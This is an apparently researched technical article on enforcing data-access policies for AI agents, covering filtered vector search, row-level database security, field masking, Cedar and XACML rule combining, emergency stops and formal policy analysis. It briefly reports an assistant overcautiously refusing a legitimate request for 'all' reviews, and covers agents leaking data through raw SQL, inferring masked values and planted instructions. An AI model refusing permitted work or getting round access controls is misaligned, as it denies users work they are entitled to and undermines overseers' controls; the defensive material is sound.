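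Giving each role its own index would solve this, but it would store each shared document once for every role that may read it. On Han and colleagues' three test collections, this took 5 to 15 times the original storage. Han and colleagues instead group documents by the exact set of roles that may read them, then copy or merge groups within a storage limit. With 10% extra storage, their method was 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier system that also builds several indexes. Its recall stayed at 0.99 or above even when the question resembled documents the role may not read, whereas the recall of a single index with post-filtering fell to between 0.90 and 0.93. For users who may read more than 80% of the store, they use one filtered index, since separate groups no longer save work. The role assignments were synthetic, so a company with messier permissions may gain less.

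Darapaneni and colleagues combine several of these methods in an example system that filters on labels during the search, checks the results again afterwards and keeps the most sensitive class of documents in a separate index. The second check takes little extra work because the filter has already narrowed the results, and it catches mistakes caused by a misconfigured filter.

Some products use a model to judge which passages are confidential, so the company doesn't have to label them. However, *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of methods for protecting retrieved data, reports that one enterprise confidentiality filter's recall dropped to 74% when users left the project's name out of their questions. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) instead places a gate between the assistant and the store that decides on access to each document from the requester's role and relationships. The gate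 never reads the text of the request, so a cleverly worded question can't influence its decision.

Keyword search has fewer of these problems. The engine keeps a list of the documents that contain each word, and it can intersect that list exactly with the documents Dana may read. Forbidden documents can still leak information subtly by affecting the order of permitted ones, because engines give rare words more weight and usually calculate rarity across the whole store. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) leaves this influence outside its system's guarantee because removing it would require separate statistics for each audience.

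When the assistant later opens the contract it found, the enforcement point should check access again. The search relied on a label in the index, which may be out of date, and the document ID in the fetch may have come from somewhere other than the search. The fetch is for one document, so a new decision takes less work than checking a whole result list.

### Turning a policy into a query condition

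Dana's SQL query totals third-quarter invoices by supplier. The decision point can't evaluate millions of invoices one at a time, so it uses partial evaluation. It works out as much of the policy as it can from the facts it already has and returns the rest as a condition on the data.

Suppose the company has this rule:

```
permit reading an invoice when
    user.department = "finance"
    and invoice.region = user.region
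    and invoice.legal_hold = false
```

The decision point knows that Dana works in finance and that her region is Europe, but it doesn't know which invoices the query will touch. The test on her department comes out true and drops away. The other two tests depend on the invoice, so they remain, with "Europe" filled in. The database then runs a query equivalent to this one:

```sql
SELECT supplier, SUM(amount)
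FROM invoices
WHERE quarter = '2026-Q3'
  AND region = 'Europe'        -- from the policy
  AND legal_hold = FALSE       -- from the policy
GROUP BY supplier;
```

For a colleague in marketing, the first test is false, so the whole rule fails. If no other rule permits the read, the decision point can deny the query without contacting the database, so deny-by-default still applies. If every test is true, the query needs no extra condition. When several permit rules produce conditions, they are joined by OR because meeting any one of them is enough.

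The database must be able to evaluate the remaining condition. It can filter invoices by region, for example, because the invoice table has a region column. If the condition is whether the supplier is under investigation, and only the legal department's case system holds that fact, the company has to copy the fact into the database, check rows individually or refuse the query.

Row filtering can also mislead an agent. Dana asked why supplier costs rose, but the filtered total covers only European invoices that aren't under legal hold. The query succeeds and nothing in its result shows that rows are missing, so an assistant could easily present the figure as the company's total. Returning a note that the results were filtered seems sensible, even though it reveals that other invoices exist.

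### Row, column and cell rules in the database

With row-level security, a database itself applies such conditions to every statement it receives, whether from an agent, a report or a person. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) put document vectors and permissions in one PostgreSQL database and tested it with 50,000 documents. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites their result that row-level security cut leakage between tenants (the separate customers or departments sharing the store) from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Queries limited to one tenant also had 74% lower latency than with the usual separate stores.

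Column rules determine which attributes of a permitted row the user may see. Cell rules combine row and column rules. In a technical brief for its Deep Data Security product, Oracle (2026) gives the example of a staff table. Employees can see their own records but change only their contact details, and managers can change the salaries of their direct reports but not their own. A plain column rule can't express this, because a manager may change some values in the salary column but not others.

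Oracle's database denies access unless a policy grants it, and it rewrites each query to apply those policies. Oracle calls Deep Data Security the policy decision point and the SQL engine the enforcement point. The query still runs, but any cell the user is not allowed to see comes back as NULL, the database's marker for a missing value. An agent could therefore report that an employee has no recorded salary when the salary is only hidden. Oracle provides functions that distinguish hidden values from missing ones, but they only help if the agent's query uses them. Oracle's brief describes the design but gives no measurements.

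Row rules work only if the database receives the user's identity. Many applications connect through one shared account with wide privileges, and the database then applies that account's permissions to every user. Oracle passes the user's identity to the database in a token, together with roles and attributes from the company's login service. Without something like this, the database can't filter rows by Dana's region.

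A stored procedure offers a narrower route because it is a fixed, named piece of SQL that an agent can run but not rewrite. It can run with its author's rights instead of the caller's. For example, a procedure could give Dana the company-wide total for each supplier without letting her read any invoice outside Europe. Oracle's version allows temporary extra privileges for calculations such as aggregate sales figures, and companies can restrict those privileges to trusted workflows so that SQL written by an agent can't trigger them. But if a procedure's code pastes an argument into a new SQL statement, whoever controls the argument may gain all of the procedure author's rights.

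### Why checking the text of a query is weaker

A gateway could instead inspect the SQL that the agent writes and reject anything suspicious. Platonov and Turner (2026), in *Access control for AI agents on Rails*, describe this approach at the software consultancy Evil Martians, where an internal assistant could run any single SELECT statement but no statement that changed data. When the developers asked for all active peer reviews, using ordinary wording and no prompt injection, the assistant returned written feedback and scores from their demonstration data, plus an unrequested column of reviewers' names. The application's permission rules all still worked, but the SQL queries bypassed them.

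Adding a permission condition to the text is treacherous too. Suppose the assistant's query ends like this, because Dana also wants disputed invoices:

```sql
WHERE quarter = '2026-Q3' OR disputed = TRUE
```

If an agent requests invoices that are from the third quarter or disputed, and a gateway appends `AND region = 'Europe'`, SQL applies the AND before the OR. The region test then limits only the disputed invoices, and the query returns third-quarter invoices from every region. Brackets around the original condition fix this example, but joins, subqueries and views need other fixes. A view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, can also read from tables that are not named in the query text.

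A text check also has to interpret the query exactly as the database will. Platonov and Turner's assistant uses a PostgreSQL parser, but the application runs on SQLite, so they restrict queries to a tested subset of SQL that both accept. They chose not to rewrite queries. Raw SQL works only on tables whose rows and columns are all open to the user. For other tables, the assistant has to use a second tool that accepts a table name, exact-match filters, columns, a sort order and a limit. That tool applies the application's own row rule and a list of allowed columns. Every table, including a new one, is unavailable until somebody writes a rule for it.

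In a repeat of the test, the assistant returned the two reviews that the user was allowed to see, without scores or feedback. The drawbacks were more tool calls and less flexible queries. The assistant was also too cautious for a while. It refused a request for all current reviews in the company, apparently because it took the word "all" as an attempt to get around the rules. A change to its prompt fixed this without changing anyone's access.

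Enforcement inside the database is stronger in principle because it acts after the database has worked out which tables and rows the query touches. Evil Martians didn't use it because SQLite has no row-level security, and database views or roles would have duplicated rules already in the application's code. The two copies could then have become inconsistent. Oracle addresses this by moving the rules into the database for every application. That is a much larger project, but Oracle lets a company exempt old applications and begin with its agents.

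The database company EDB also combines the policy with the query in a single SQL statement, drawing on the user's identity, declared purpose, permissions, row rules and "inferred intent". Inferred intent is a guess that planted text could influence, so it would be safer to use it only to restrict access.

### Hiding tools the agent may not use

Partial evaluation can also shorten the list of tools an agent sees. When an agent asks AWS's gateway for its tools, the gateway evaluates the policy with each tool's arguments left unknown. If the policy would deny every call to a tool, whatever the arguments, the gateway leaves that tool off the list.

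Suppose a policy lets an assistant issue refunds below $500 and has no rule that permits deleting invoices. The refund tool stays on the agent's tool list because some amounts would be allowed, but the deletion tool is removed. The agent then doesn't make plans that depend on a tool it can't use, and an attacker who plants instructions has fewer tools to exploit.

AWS slightly overstates the case when it argues that a model can't try to invoke a tool it doesn't know exists. A planted instruction can supply the name, and a model that sees `create_invoice` could guess `delete_invoice`. The gateway still checks every call, so knowing a tool's name isn't enough to use it, but a company that only shortened the list of tools shown to the model would lack this protection.

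The same approach works for smaller details. Evil Martians' assistant looks up the database's structure with a tool that lists only the permitted columns of protected tables. The data company Redpanda has a gateway that includes limits on arguments in the tool descriptions it shows to agents. If a query may return at most 100 rows, the agent learns this before its first attempt. Redpanda's documentation, *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies*, states that the gateway rejects calls outside the limits, so the description helps agents avoid rejected calls but doesn't enforce the limits.

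### Labels and masked fields in documents

Search indexes store documents as chunks, so a permission on a contract has to apply to every chunk made from it. Arceo and Narsing attach the owner's attributes to a document when it enters the store, and each chunk inherits them. Nobody has to classify chunks by hand, and the search and the later fetch use the same attributes.

Inheritance works poorly when parts of a document differ in sensitivity. Dana needs the price clauses of contract-4471, but its appendix lists the supplier's bank details. If the whole contract takes the label of its most sensitive part, she can't read the prices. When a tool returns structured data, the enforcement point can allow the call and change the response before the model receives it. Redpanda's gateway can replace a value with a placeholder or a hash (a fixed-length code calculated from the value), keep only its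 last few characters, or drop the field.

The hash lets an agent match records without seeing the original values, since equal inputs give equal hashes. It gives little protection to short values such as social security numbers. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so an ordinary computer can hash them all and look up the match. Salting, which mixes extra data into the calculation, makes guessing harder, but Redpanda does not yet support it. Replacing each value with a random placeholder and storing the mapping elsewhere would be safer.

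Deny-by-default can also apply to fields. In Redpanda's normal mode, a field with no rule passes through, so the agent will receive any new field that a supplier system adds. In allowlist mode, the agent receives only fields that somebody has explicitly kept. If `bank_account` is renamed `iban`, a rule that masks `bank_account` no longer matches. A strict rule then denies the whole call, but rules created in Redpanda's form tolerate a missing field by default, so `iban` passes through unmasked in normal mode and is dropped in allowlist mode.

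Redpanda can also remove items from a list, such as every supplier with a priority below 8. This filter denies by default, so it removes items that have no priority field too.

Masking hides a column's values in query results, but a caller may still be able to infer them. Redpanda warns that if a SQL tool lets a caller filter on a masked column, the caller can test a guess by checking whether any rows come back. If the tool also accepted greater-than and less-than conditions, about 17 such queries would be enough to find a salary below $100,000 to the nearest dollar. The masking rule therefore has to cover filter conditions as well as results.

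### Products that put a gate on data connectors

Several companies now sell or publish these controls ready-made. CData's Connect AI added a policy engine in December 2026. It checks each query, each request for a database's structure and each MCP tool call before the request reaches the source (Lagonsin, 2026, *CData launches policy engine for AI agent data access*). Microsoft's open-source SQL MCP Server uses a configuration file that lists which tables, views and stored procedures to expose, with the permissions on each. StackOne, whose gateway connects agents to business software, uses rules written in the Cedar language. Its documentation, *Policies*, covers rules for tools, fields, argument values and personal data.

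They differ most in what happens to something that no administrator has thought about:

| Product | What the rules cover | Anything without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| CData Connect AI | Connections, tables, views, stored procedures | Denied, once an administrator turns policies on |
| Microsoft SQL MCP Server | Tables, views, stored procedures | Not exposed |
| Oracle Deep Data Security | Rows, columns, cells | Denied |
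| Redpanda data policies | Response fields, list items, arguments | Passes, unless allowlist mode is on |
| StackOne policies | Tools, fields, argument values, personal data | Passes, within separate connector settings |

The last two products have another layer that decides which tools an agent may call, and their data rules only remove access that this layer has allowed, so they aren't necessarily less safe. But such rules are easy to get wrong. StackOne gives the example of a rule against tools matching `*delete*`, which misses `okta_remove_user_from_group`. The pattern `salary` also doesn't match `employee.compensation.salary`. In a list of permitted names, the same mistakes would block access instead of allowing it.

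Databricks' *Tutorial* on coding agents shows a case where blocking is reasonable. An administrator gives a team access to GitHub through Databricks' gateway, which logs every tool call, and attaches a ready-made policy that blocks write operations. The connection is meant for reading, so the policy only has to recognise writes. If some repositories were confidential, the policy wouldn't stop agents from reading them.

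Products also differ in what they do when they can't mask data. Redpanda denies a call when it can't enforce a matching rule. StackOne scans responses for personal data, but if a response is streamed, too large or impossible to scan, it returns the response unredacted and logs the omission. An agent that requests a large enough export could therefore receive phone numbers that the scan would remove from a smaller one. StackOne's policies also don't apply to calls made with only a project's API key, because those calls don't identify a user. A company has to limit them through the connector settings.

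### When copied permissions go stale

All these filters depend on labels, which are usually copies of permissions in the source system. Suppose that on Monday the legal department restricts contract-4471 to its own staff. The document system enforces this at once, but the search index may still hold 80 chunks of the contract marked as readable by finance. Dana's assistant can find each chunk until somebody updates its label. Darapaneni and colleagues call label filtering brittle for this reason. A change in Dana's job is easier to handle. If she moves to marketing and her department comes from her access token, her next token applies the change to every search, with no update to the index.

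Budigi and Sirigiri trace part of the problem to the usual design, in which one system stores vectors, another stores permissions and a third caches results. Each needs its own update, so a query that arrives between updates reads inconsistent data. In a single database, one transaction can change the text, vector and label together, and Budigi and Sirigiri found no period of inconsistency when they tested this. Changes in the original document system still take time to reach that database.

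Withdrawing access can also damage an index. Removing a role's vectors from one large HNSW graph may cut the links that lead to other vectors, and Han and colleagues warn that the company may then have to rebuild the whole graph. Their groups keep the change local. Updating a label and filtering on it avoids the rebuild, but searches again spend time on forbidden vectors.

Wrong labels are as bad as outdated ones. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that some protections based on document graphs remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are randomly wrong. Checking with the original system on every fetch limits the damage for whole documents, but the model has already received the chunks of text returned by the search. For sensitive collections, search results also need that check before they reach the model.

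Summaries are harder because they mix several sources. If Dana's assistant summarises a contract open to finance and legal along with a budget open to finance and HR, only finance should be able to read the summary. Liu applies this rule to an assistant's long-term memory. Each item lists the people who were present when the assistant recorded it, and a summary that can't be split lists only the people who appear on all its sources' lists. If the system can't establish where an item came from, it either doesn't create the summary or keeps it out of use. Someone can explicitly widen access to an item, but new summaries made from it don't inherit the wider access.

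This is close to the labelling that Silverlock proposed for shared assistants. Before every call to the model, Liu's system admits an item only if everyone currently in the conversation may see it. If it can't identify someone, it admits only public items. Across 10,000 simulated conversation histories, none of the 200,000 texts it assembled for the model contained a forbidden item, while 82% of those from an unfiltered memory did. The absence of forbidden items follows from the design as long as the identities and labels are right. The more informative result is that the system found more of what users were entitled to see than the unfiltered memory did, because other people's facts no longer took up places in the results.

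A label also has to be enforced when data is read, which existing memory products often fail to do. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five of them with company rules that a newer rule had replaced. Many products keep the old rule and mark it as invalid. Graphiti in its default configuration, and mem0 with its expiry filter switched off, returned the old rule in every test and ranked it above the new one. In 43% of 1,620 trials, agents then took the action that the new rule prohibited. Telling agents to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which fact was outdated, while a filter in the store reduced it to zero.

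These were outdated instructions, not withdrawn reading rights, but a memory that returns records marked invalid could also return records marked restricted. The filter's perfect result also depended on Shen and colleagues marking the old rules directly. When they announced the change only in ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old rule in four of nine cases, Zep in six, and the other three products in none. A company that withdraws access should therefore send the change to the memory as structured data rather than rely on a model to detect it in a message.

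If the assistant caches its answer to Dana's question and reuses it for a colleague, the colleague sees information based on Dana's permissions instead of their own. The cache must therefore keep answers separate by user or by permission, and discard them when the sources or permissions change. Caching the access decisions themselves makes checks faster but raises a similar problem.

Evil Martians found that review content also remained in the application's change history, where a later mistake in a rule could expose it. The developers encrypted the free text, kept sensitive fields out of the change history and added a test that fails if one of those fields appears on the assistant's list of allowed columns.

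## How rules are combined so that hard denials win

An enterprise policy can contain hundreds of rules written by different departments, and several may match the same request. If one rule allows the request and another denies it, the decision point still has to return a single answer. It uses a combining algorithm, a procedure that turns the results of many rules into one decision.

Security teams usually want some denials to hold no matter what rules other people write later. A hard denial occurs when a deny rule matches the request, and no allow rule can override it. An implicit denial occurs only because no rule permits the request, so a new allow rule can lift it.

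In a pair of refund rules from AWS, the first permits refunds below $500 and the second forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. AWS writes that a refund over $500 "will always be denied", but this is true only while no other rule permits it. If a colleague adds a rule that permits managers to refund up to $2,000, a manager's $800 refund on a recent order will go through. The same manager still can't refund a four-month-old order, because the 90-day limit is a hard denial.

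### Precedence and evaluation order

Hard denials depend on precedence, which determines which result wins when rules disagree, rather than on the order in which the software evaluates the rules. Engineers sometimes confuse the two by saying that denials fire first. A decision point can evaluate every allow rule first and still deny the request because of a deny rule it evaluates last. The OASIS standard XACML lets an implementation evaluate rules in any order as long as it produces the specified result.

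Evaluation order affects how many rules the decision point has to evaluate. Suppose a policy has 10 deny rules and 190 allow rules, and the decision point stops as soon as the answer is certain. If it starts with the deny rules, a request that matches one of them takes at most 10 evaluations. If it starts with the allow rules, the same request may take 200. The order makes no difference for a request that ends up allowed, because the decision point must find one matching allow rule and check that none of the 10 deny rules match either way.

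Rule order can also affect which reasons the decision point reports. If it stops at the first matching deny rule, it can report only that rule. An administrator who corrects it may then see the request denied again by a second rule.

Cedar's authorizer evaluates every rule it receives and returns a list of the ones that determined the answer. According to Cedar's documentation, the list contains the matching allow rules if the request is allowed and the matching deny rules if it is a hard denial, and it is empty for an implicit denial. If somebody complains about a refusal, a new allow rule would fix it when the list is empty but would have no effect when the list names a deny rule.

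### Cedar's permit and forbid rules

Cedar calls allow rules "permit" and deny rules "forbid". A request satisfies a rule when it meets all of the rule's conditions. Leaving aside rules that raise errors, the whole combining algorithm fits in one line:

allow(request) ⇔ the request satisfies at least one permit, and it satisfies no forbid

Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, gives the same statement as a formal definition. It is easier to reason about as sets. Let P be the set of all requests that satisfy at least one permit, and F the set of all requests that satisfy at least one forbid. The set of allowed requests is then everything in P that is not in F:

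A = P \ F

Several things follow from this:

- The order of the rules doesn't matter. P and F simply pool the requests that each rule matches, and pooling them in another order gives the same sets.
- Adding a forbid never widens access, because F can only grow.
- Adding a permit never narrows access, because P can only grow.
- Deleting rules has the opposite effects, so deleting a forbid can widen access and deleting a permit can't.
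- Once a request is in F, no change to the permits can allow it.

The last consequence makes a denial hard and lets people review a forbid on its own, without reading existing permits or guessing at future ones. This matters for agents because a company may connect new tools every week and write permits for each. If a forbid keeps agents away from payroll data, nobody has to recheck it when someone adds a permit.

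AWS has proved these properties with Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* presents the theorem that the authorizer always returns deny if the request satisfies any forbid in the policy set. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* lists another theorem, that evaluation order doesn't change the result. The proofs apply to a model of the authorizer, and the production code is a separate program in Rust. AWS compares the two every night on millions of random inputs, which provides strong evidence, but not proof, that the production code matches the model.

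The theorems also apply only to the rules that the authorizer receives. An application with thousands of rules may select the relevant ones for each request, which AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* calls policy slicing. Missing a permit causes a wrong refusal at worst, but missing a forbid may lead the authorizer to allow a request that the company meant to ban. A company that selects rules this way should test that every selection includes the forbids that apply to all users and resources.

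### Deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable

XACML lets each policy name its own combining algorithm. OASIS defines three common ones as follows:

- Deny-overrides: if any rule denies the request, the result is deny. Otherwise, if any rule permits it, the result is permit.
- Permit-overrides: if any rule permits the request, the result is permit. Otherwise, if any rule denies it, the result is deny.
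- First-applicable: the decision point takes the rules in their listed order, and the first one that matches gives the result.

Priority order closely resembles first-applicable. Each rule has a rank, and the highest-ranked matching rule determines the decision. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that extends the XACML model to formats other than XML, keeps all three of these algorithms.

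Suppose that Dana's company has a payroll forecast in its document store with two labels, "finance" and "payroll". Two rules bear on it, written here in Cedar:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { principal.role == "finance-analyst" &&
       resource.labels.contains("finance") };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { context has agent &&
       resource.labels.contains("payroll") };
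```

The first rule lets finance analysts read finance documents. The second bans agents, identified by name in the decision input, from payroll documents. Both rules match when Dana's assistant requests the forecast on her behalf. Only the permit matches when Dana opens it herself, and only the forbid matches when a marketing colleague's assistant requests it.

| Combining algorithm | Dana's assistant | Dana herself | Marketing colleague's assistant |
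|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| First-applicable, permit listed first | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| First-applicable, forbid listed first | Deny | Allow | Deny |

The algorithms give different results only for Dana's assistant, because only its request matches both rules. A test suite without such a request would pass under every algorithm.

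Permit-overrides is a poor fit for deny-by-default, where a deny rule is useful only if it can override an allow rule. If one permit is enough to allow a request, and a request without a permit fails anyway, an administrator could delete the forbid in this example without changing any cell in that row.

XACML's deny-unless-permit algorithm returns permit if any rule permits, even when another rule denies, so despite its name it does not enforce hard denials. To get Cedar's behaviour, a company can put its rules in a policy that uses deny-overrides and place that policy inside a policy set that uses deny-unless-permit. The inner policy makes denials win, and the outer set turns every result other than permit into a denial.

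Nesting policies can also undo a hard denial. Suppose the legal department's policy uses deny-overrides and denies an agent access to a contract, while the finance department's policy permits it. If the company combines the two policies with permit-overrides, the agent can read the contract. The legal department's denial holds only if the combining algorithm at every higher level preserves it.

Evaluation order in XACML can also affect which obligations apply. An obligation is an instruction attached to a rule, such as to mask a column. Suppose two rules permit Dana's invoice query, but only one requires masking. Under permit-overrides, the decision point may stop at the rule without the obligation, and the bank-account column then comes back unmasked. OASIS warns that the set of obligations is not deterministic and offers ordered versions of the algorithm that evaluate rules in the order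 listed. Deny-overrides avoids the problem for allowed requests because the decision point must evaluate every rule before returning permit.

### How four agent systems resolve conflicts

AgentCore Policy, the policy layer for AWS's agent gateway, uses Cedar's algorithm unchanged. Once a company attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway blocks every tool call unless at least one permit matches it and no forbid does. Amazon's older cloud permission system, IAM, also denies by default and lets an explicit deny override any allow, so administrators who use AWS may already know these rules.

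StackOne, which also uses Cedar, promises that "a deny always wins". Its allow rules restrict nothing and can't undo a denial. Since the connector settings already grant access, the rules affect access mainly through denials.

SecureAuth's *Access Policies* describes a gateway that checks active rules in priority order, from top to bottom, and applies only the first match. A ban on deletion tools therefore works only if no broader allow rule is above it. SecureAuth reduces this risk by placing each new deny rule at the top of the list and each new allow rule at the bottom. The rule editor's preview also lists every overlapping rule with the opposite effect and shows a warning when an allow would override a deny.

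These defaults can still produce surprises. To make a server read-only, an administrator needs rules allowing the tools that read data, placed above a rule that denies everything else. If the administrator writes the allow rules first and then the denial, the denial goes to the top and blocks reads too. That mistake is noticeable, but if somebody drags an allow rule above a denial, it opens access and nobody complains.

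An advantage of first match is that administrators can write a general ban and put exceptions above it, in the order in which people naturally explain such rules. This suits a short list with one owner. When several departments add rules, the effect of each rule depends on the rules above it, so someone has to own the order of the whole list.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, combine fixed layers with first match. Agentao is open-source software that runs an agent's tool calls on the user's own machine. For each call it works through these layers:

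1. It denies anything that fails fixed safety checks.
2. If the user has chosen read-only mode, it denies any tool that can change something.
3. It denies anything that matches a deny rule for the current run.
4. It goes through the rules set by the user or the host application, and the first match decides.
5. It does the same with the preset rules for the chosen mode.
6. If nothing has matched, it asks a person to confirm the call when the tool requires confirmation, and otherwise allows it.

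The first three layers can only deny, so their denials are hard. A rule for one run, such as a ban on network access during a sensitive task, stays in force even if the user's general rules allow network access. Jin and colleagues made this a separate layer because broader allow rules should not override task-specific restrictions.

Denials in the fourth and fifth layers are weaker. For example, the mode that allows edits within a project denies destructive commands, but a user's rule that allows all shell commands comes earlier and would override that denial unless the fixed safety checks catch the command. Plugins are safer in this respect, since a plugin's check before a tool call can deny the call or send it for confirmation but can't turn a denial into permission. Because of the last layer, Agentao is not deny-by-default for known tools.

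| System | What decides a conflict | Can a new allow rule undo a denial? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Policy | Any matching forbid | No |
| StackOne | Any matching deny | No |
| SecureAuth | First matching rule from the top | Yes, if it stands above the deny rule |
| Agentao | Three deny-only layers, then first match | Only in the user, host and mode rules |

For data that agents must never read, the first two designs are easier to rely on, because an administrator can confirm a ban by reading one rule. Agentao's design is nearly as easy to rely on for anything an administrator can put in its first three layers. SecureAuth's design can give the same protection, but only while its list stays in the right order.

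### Emergency stops

Hard denials make it possible to stop agents quickly. AWS's *Common policy patterns* gives this Cedar rule for shutting down a whole gateway:

```
forbid(principal, action, resource);
```

A forbid rule with no conditions matches every request, so the set of forbidden requests, F, contains every possible request and the set of allowed requests, A, is empty. An administrator can add such a rule during an incident to block all access without finding or editing any permits. Deleting the rule afterwards restores exactly the earlier access, whereas an administrator who had deleted permits would have to reconstruct them.

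Narrower versions disable one tool, one user or one AWS account. A company that finds a fault in its refund tool can forbid that tool while its agents continue their other work. AWS's example names a specific gateway, so the same tool would remain available through any other gateway the company runs.

The rule that blocks a suspended user fails if the login service issues that user a token without a username. The rule checks that the token contains a username before comparing it with the suspended one, so a token without one doesn't match, and the user keeps whatever access the permits give. OASIS describes the same danger in XACML with a rule that grants access unless the person is a credit risk. If the decision point has no information that someone is a credit risk, it grants them access.

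The payroll rule has this weakness too. It applies only when the decision input names an agent. If an enforcement point leaves the name out, the assistant's request looks like Dana's own, and only the permit matches. A safer design also puts a positive requirement in the permit, for instance that the decision input must state whether a person or an agent is asking. A request without that information then gets an implicit denial.

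Emergency rules also differ in how soon they take effect. StackOne applies an active rule from the project's next call. Each rule covers only one project, so a company with five projects needs five emergency rules, and calls made with only an API key are still not covered. SecureAuth compiles the rules when an agent connects and uses them for the whole session. A new denial at the top of SecureAuth's list therefore applies only to sessions opened afterwards. To stop an agent that is already misbehaving, the operator also has to end its session.

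Rehearsing an emergency stop before an incident makes sense because it would reveal an open session that continues after the stop, a second gateway, or a token without the expected username. It would also show whether the stop locks out an agent that the security team needs for an investigation. If so, that agent's exception has to go into the emergency rule itself.

### Exceptions belong inside the denial

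Suppose the company introduces a payroll assistant that has to read payroll documents. An administrator writes a permit for it, but every request still fails, because the forbid on payroll data covers all agents. No permit can help. The exception has to go into the forbid, using Cedar's `unless` clause:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { context has agent &&
       resource.labels.contains("payroll") }
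unless { context.agent == "payroll-assistant" };
```

The clause exempts the payroll assistant's requests from this one forbid. It doesn't grant access, so the assistant still needs a permit, and any other matching forbid will still block it. StackOne's rule editor has a field for the same purpose. For example, a rule there can ban everyone except the finance group from the deletion tools on an HR system. If a second rule also bans those tools, the finance group needs an exemption in both.

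Writing an exception into a denial is less convenient than writing an allow rule, but it lets the people responsible for payroll data control the exceptions, and an auditor can find all of them in one place. If any department could create an exception with its own permit, the auditor would have to read the entire policy. When the owners of a denial are slow to respond, however, other teams may press for a weaker rule.

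When a list of exceptions goes out of date, it refuses too much if the exceptions are to a ban and allows too much if they are to a permission. With the forbid above, a new agent can't read payroll documents until somebody adds its name. OASIS gives an example of an exception to a permission, in which everyone in an engineering department except secretaries may change source code. The department then merges with another whose administrative assistants do the same job as secretaries. The assistants can now change the source code because nobody added their job title to the exception.

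OASIS advises avoiding exceptions of the second kind where possible. In its other example, all vice presidents may see unpublished financial data except Joe, whose title is only ceremonial and who can be indiscreet. The better solution is to put ceremonial vice presidents in their own group and leave that group out of the permission.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how easily a developer can leave out an exception while simplifying rules. A photo-sharing application had one long permit that let users see their own photos and other people's public ones. A developer split it into three rules: a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid on private files. The new forbid also blocks owners from seeing their own private photos, even though the two versions look equivalent.

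AWS fixes this by dropping the forbid and adding "unless the photo is private" to the permit for image files. That restores the original access exactly, but it turns a hard denial into an implicit one. If someone later writes a broad permit for a photo-sorting agent, for example, the agent will be able to read private photos. Keeping the forbid and adding "unless the user owns the photo" would give the same access today and still block the agent after that later permit.

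### Finding mistakes before deployment

The photo mistake came to light through formal analysis, which checks every possible request instead of a sample. Cedar has no loops, and its rules can't change any data, so software can translate a whole policy into a logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist, then searches for a request with a given property. To learn whether a new policy allows anything that the old one didn't, the analysis asks for a request that meets this condition:

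allow_new(request) and not allow_old(request)

If the solver finds a request that the old policy denied and the new one allows, the analysis can show it to the policy author as a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the change hasn't widened access.

An edit to a discount rule from AWS shows why this is worth doing. The old rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order contains limited-edition products. The author adds a condition to the exception, so that it reads "unless the order contains limited-edition products and the quantity exceeds 200". Adding a condition looks like a tightening, but the exception now covers fewer orders, and the permit therefore covers more:

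- The old rule allows quantity ≥ 50 and not limited-edition.
- The new rule allows quantity ≥ 50 and not (limited-edition and quantity > 200).
- The difference is every limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items.

AWS gives the example of an order of 73 limited-edition items. Its analysis tool reports that the new policy is more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds. Ordinary tests could easily miss the change, because tests with 10 or 250 limited-edition items fail under both versions, and a test with 73 ordinary items passes under both.

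The effect of adding a condition depends on where it goes:

| Clause that receives an extra "and" condition | Effect on access |
|---|---|
| `when` in a permit | Same or narrower |
| `unless` in a permit | Same or wider |
| `when` in a forbid | Same or wider |
| `unless` in a forbid | Same or narrower |

People get the second and third rows wrong most easily, because an extra condition feels like an extra safeguard.

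Other checks need only one version of the policy. One finds contradictory permits, which can never match. In AWS's example, the policy's author wrote "and" instead of "or", so the customer's tier has to be both gold and platinum. A second check finds redundant permits, which allow requests that another permit already allows. An administrator may delete one of the two and wrongly assume that the access is gone. A third check finds permits that a forbid cancels completely, such as a permit for gold customers' refunds below $100 alongside a forbid on all gold and platinum refunds below $500.

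In AgentCore Policy, these checks run when somebody attaches rules to a gateway. If the checks find a likely error, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem. AWS also runs them on rules that a language model drafts from an administrator's plain-language request. The software first checks that each draft refers to real tools and arguments, then looks for logical errors and uses any it finds to guide corrections. AWS reports that this makes the drafts much more accurate but gives no figures.

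The first of these checks addresses a mistake that SecureAuth warns about. A deny rule with a misspelled tool name matches nothing, so the broad allow rule below it lets the calls through, even though the rules appear to block them.

An analysis tool can have errors, and one that wrongly approved a policy would be worse than none. Torlak, who works at AWS, therefore proved five Cedar analyses correct in Lean. They check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one policy allows everything another does, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies never allow the same request. The proofs show that, if the SMT solver is correct, the analyses neither miss violations nor report false ones.

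She then ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers, with 2 to 15 rules each. The tool found likely authoring mistakes in three, where some rules duplicated others or made them pointless. Individual queries typically took less than 40 milliseconds, and the largest application needed 448 queries and 7 seconds. These policies are small, so the times are weak evidence of how fast the tool would be for an enterprise with thousands of rules. But if experts' short examples contain such mistakes, larger policies by less experienced authors probably contain more.

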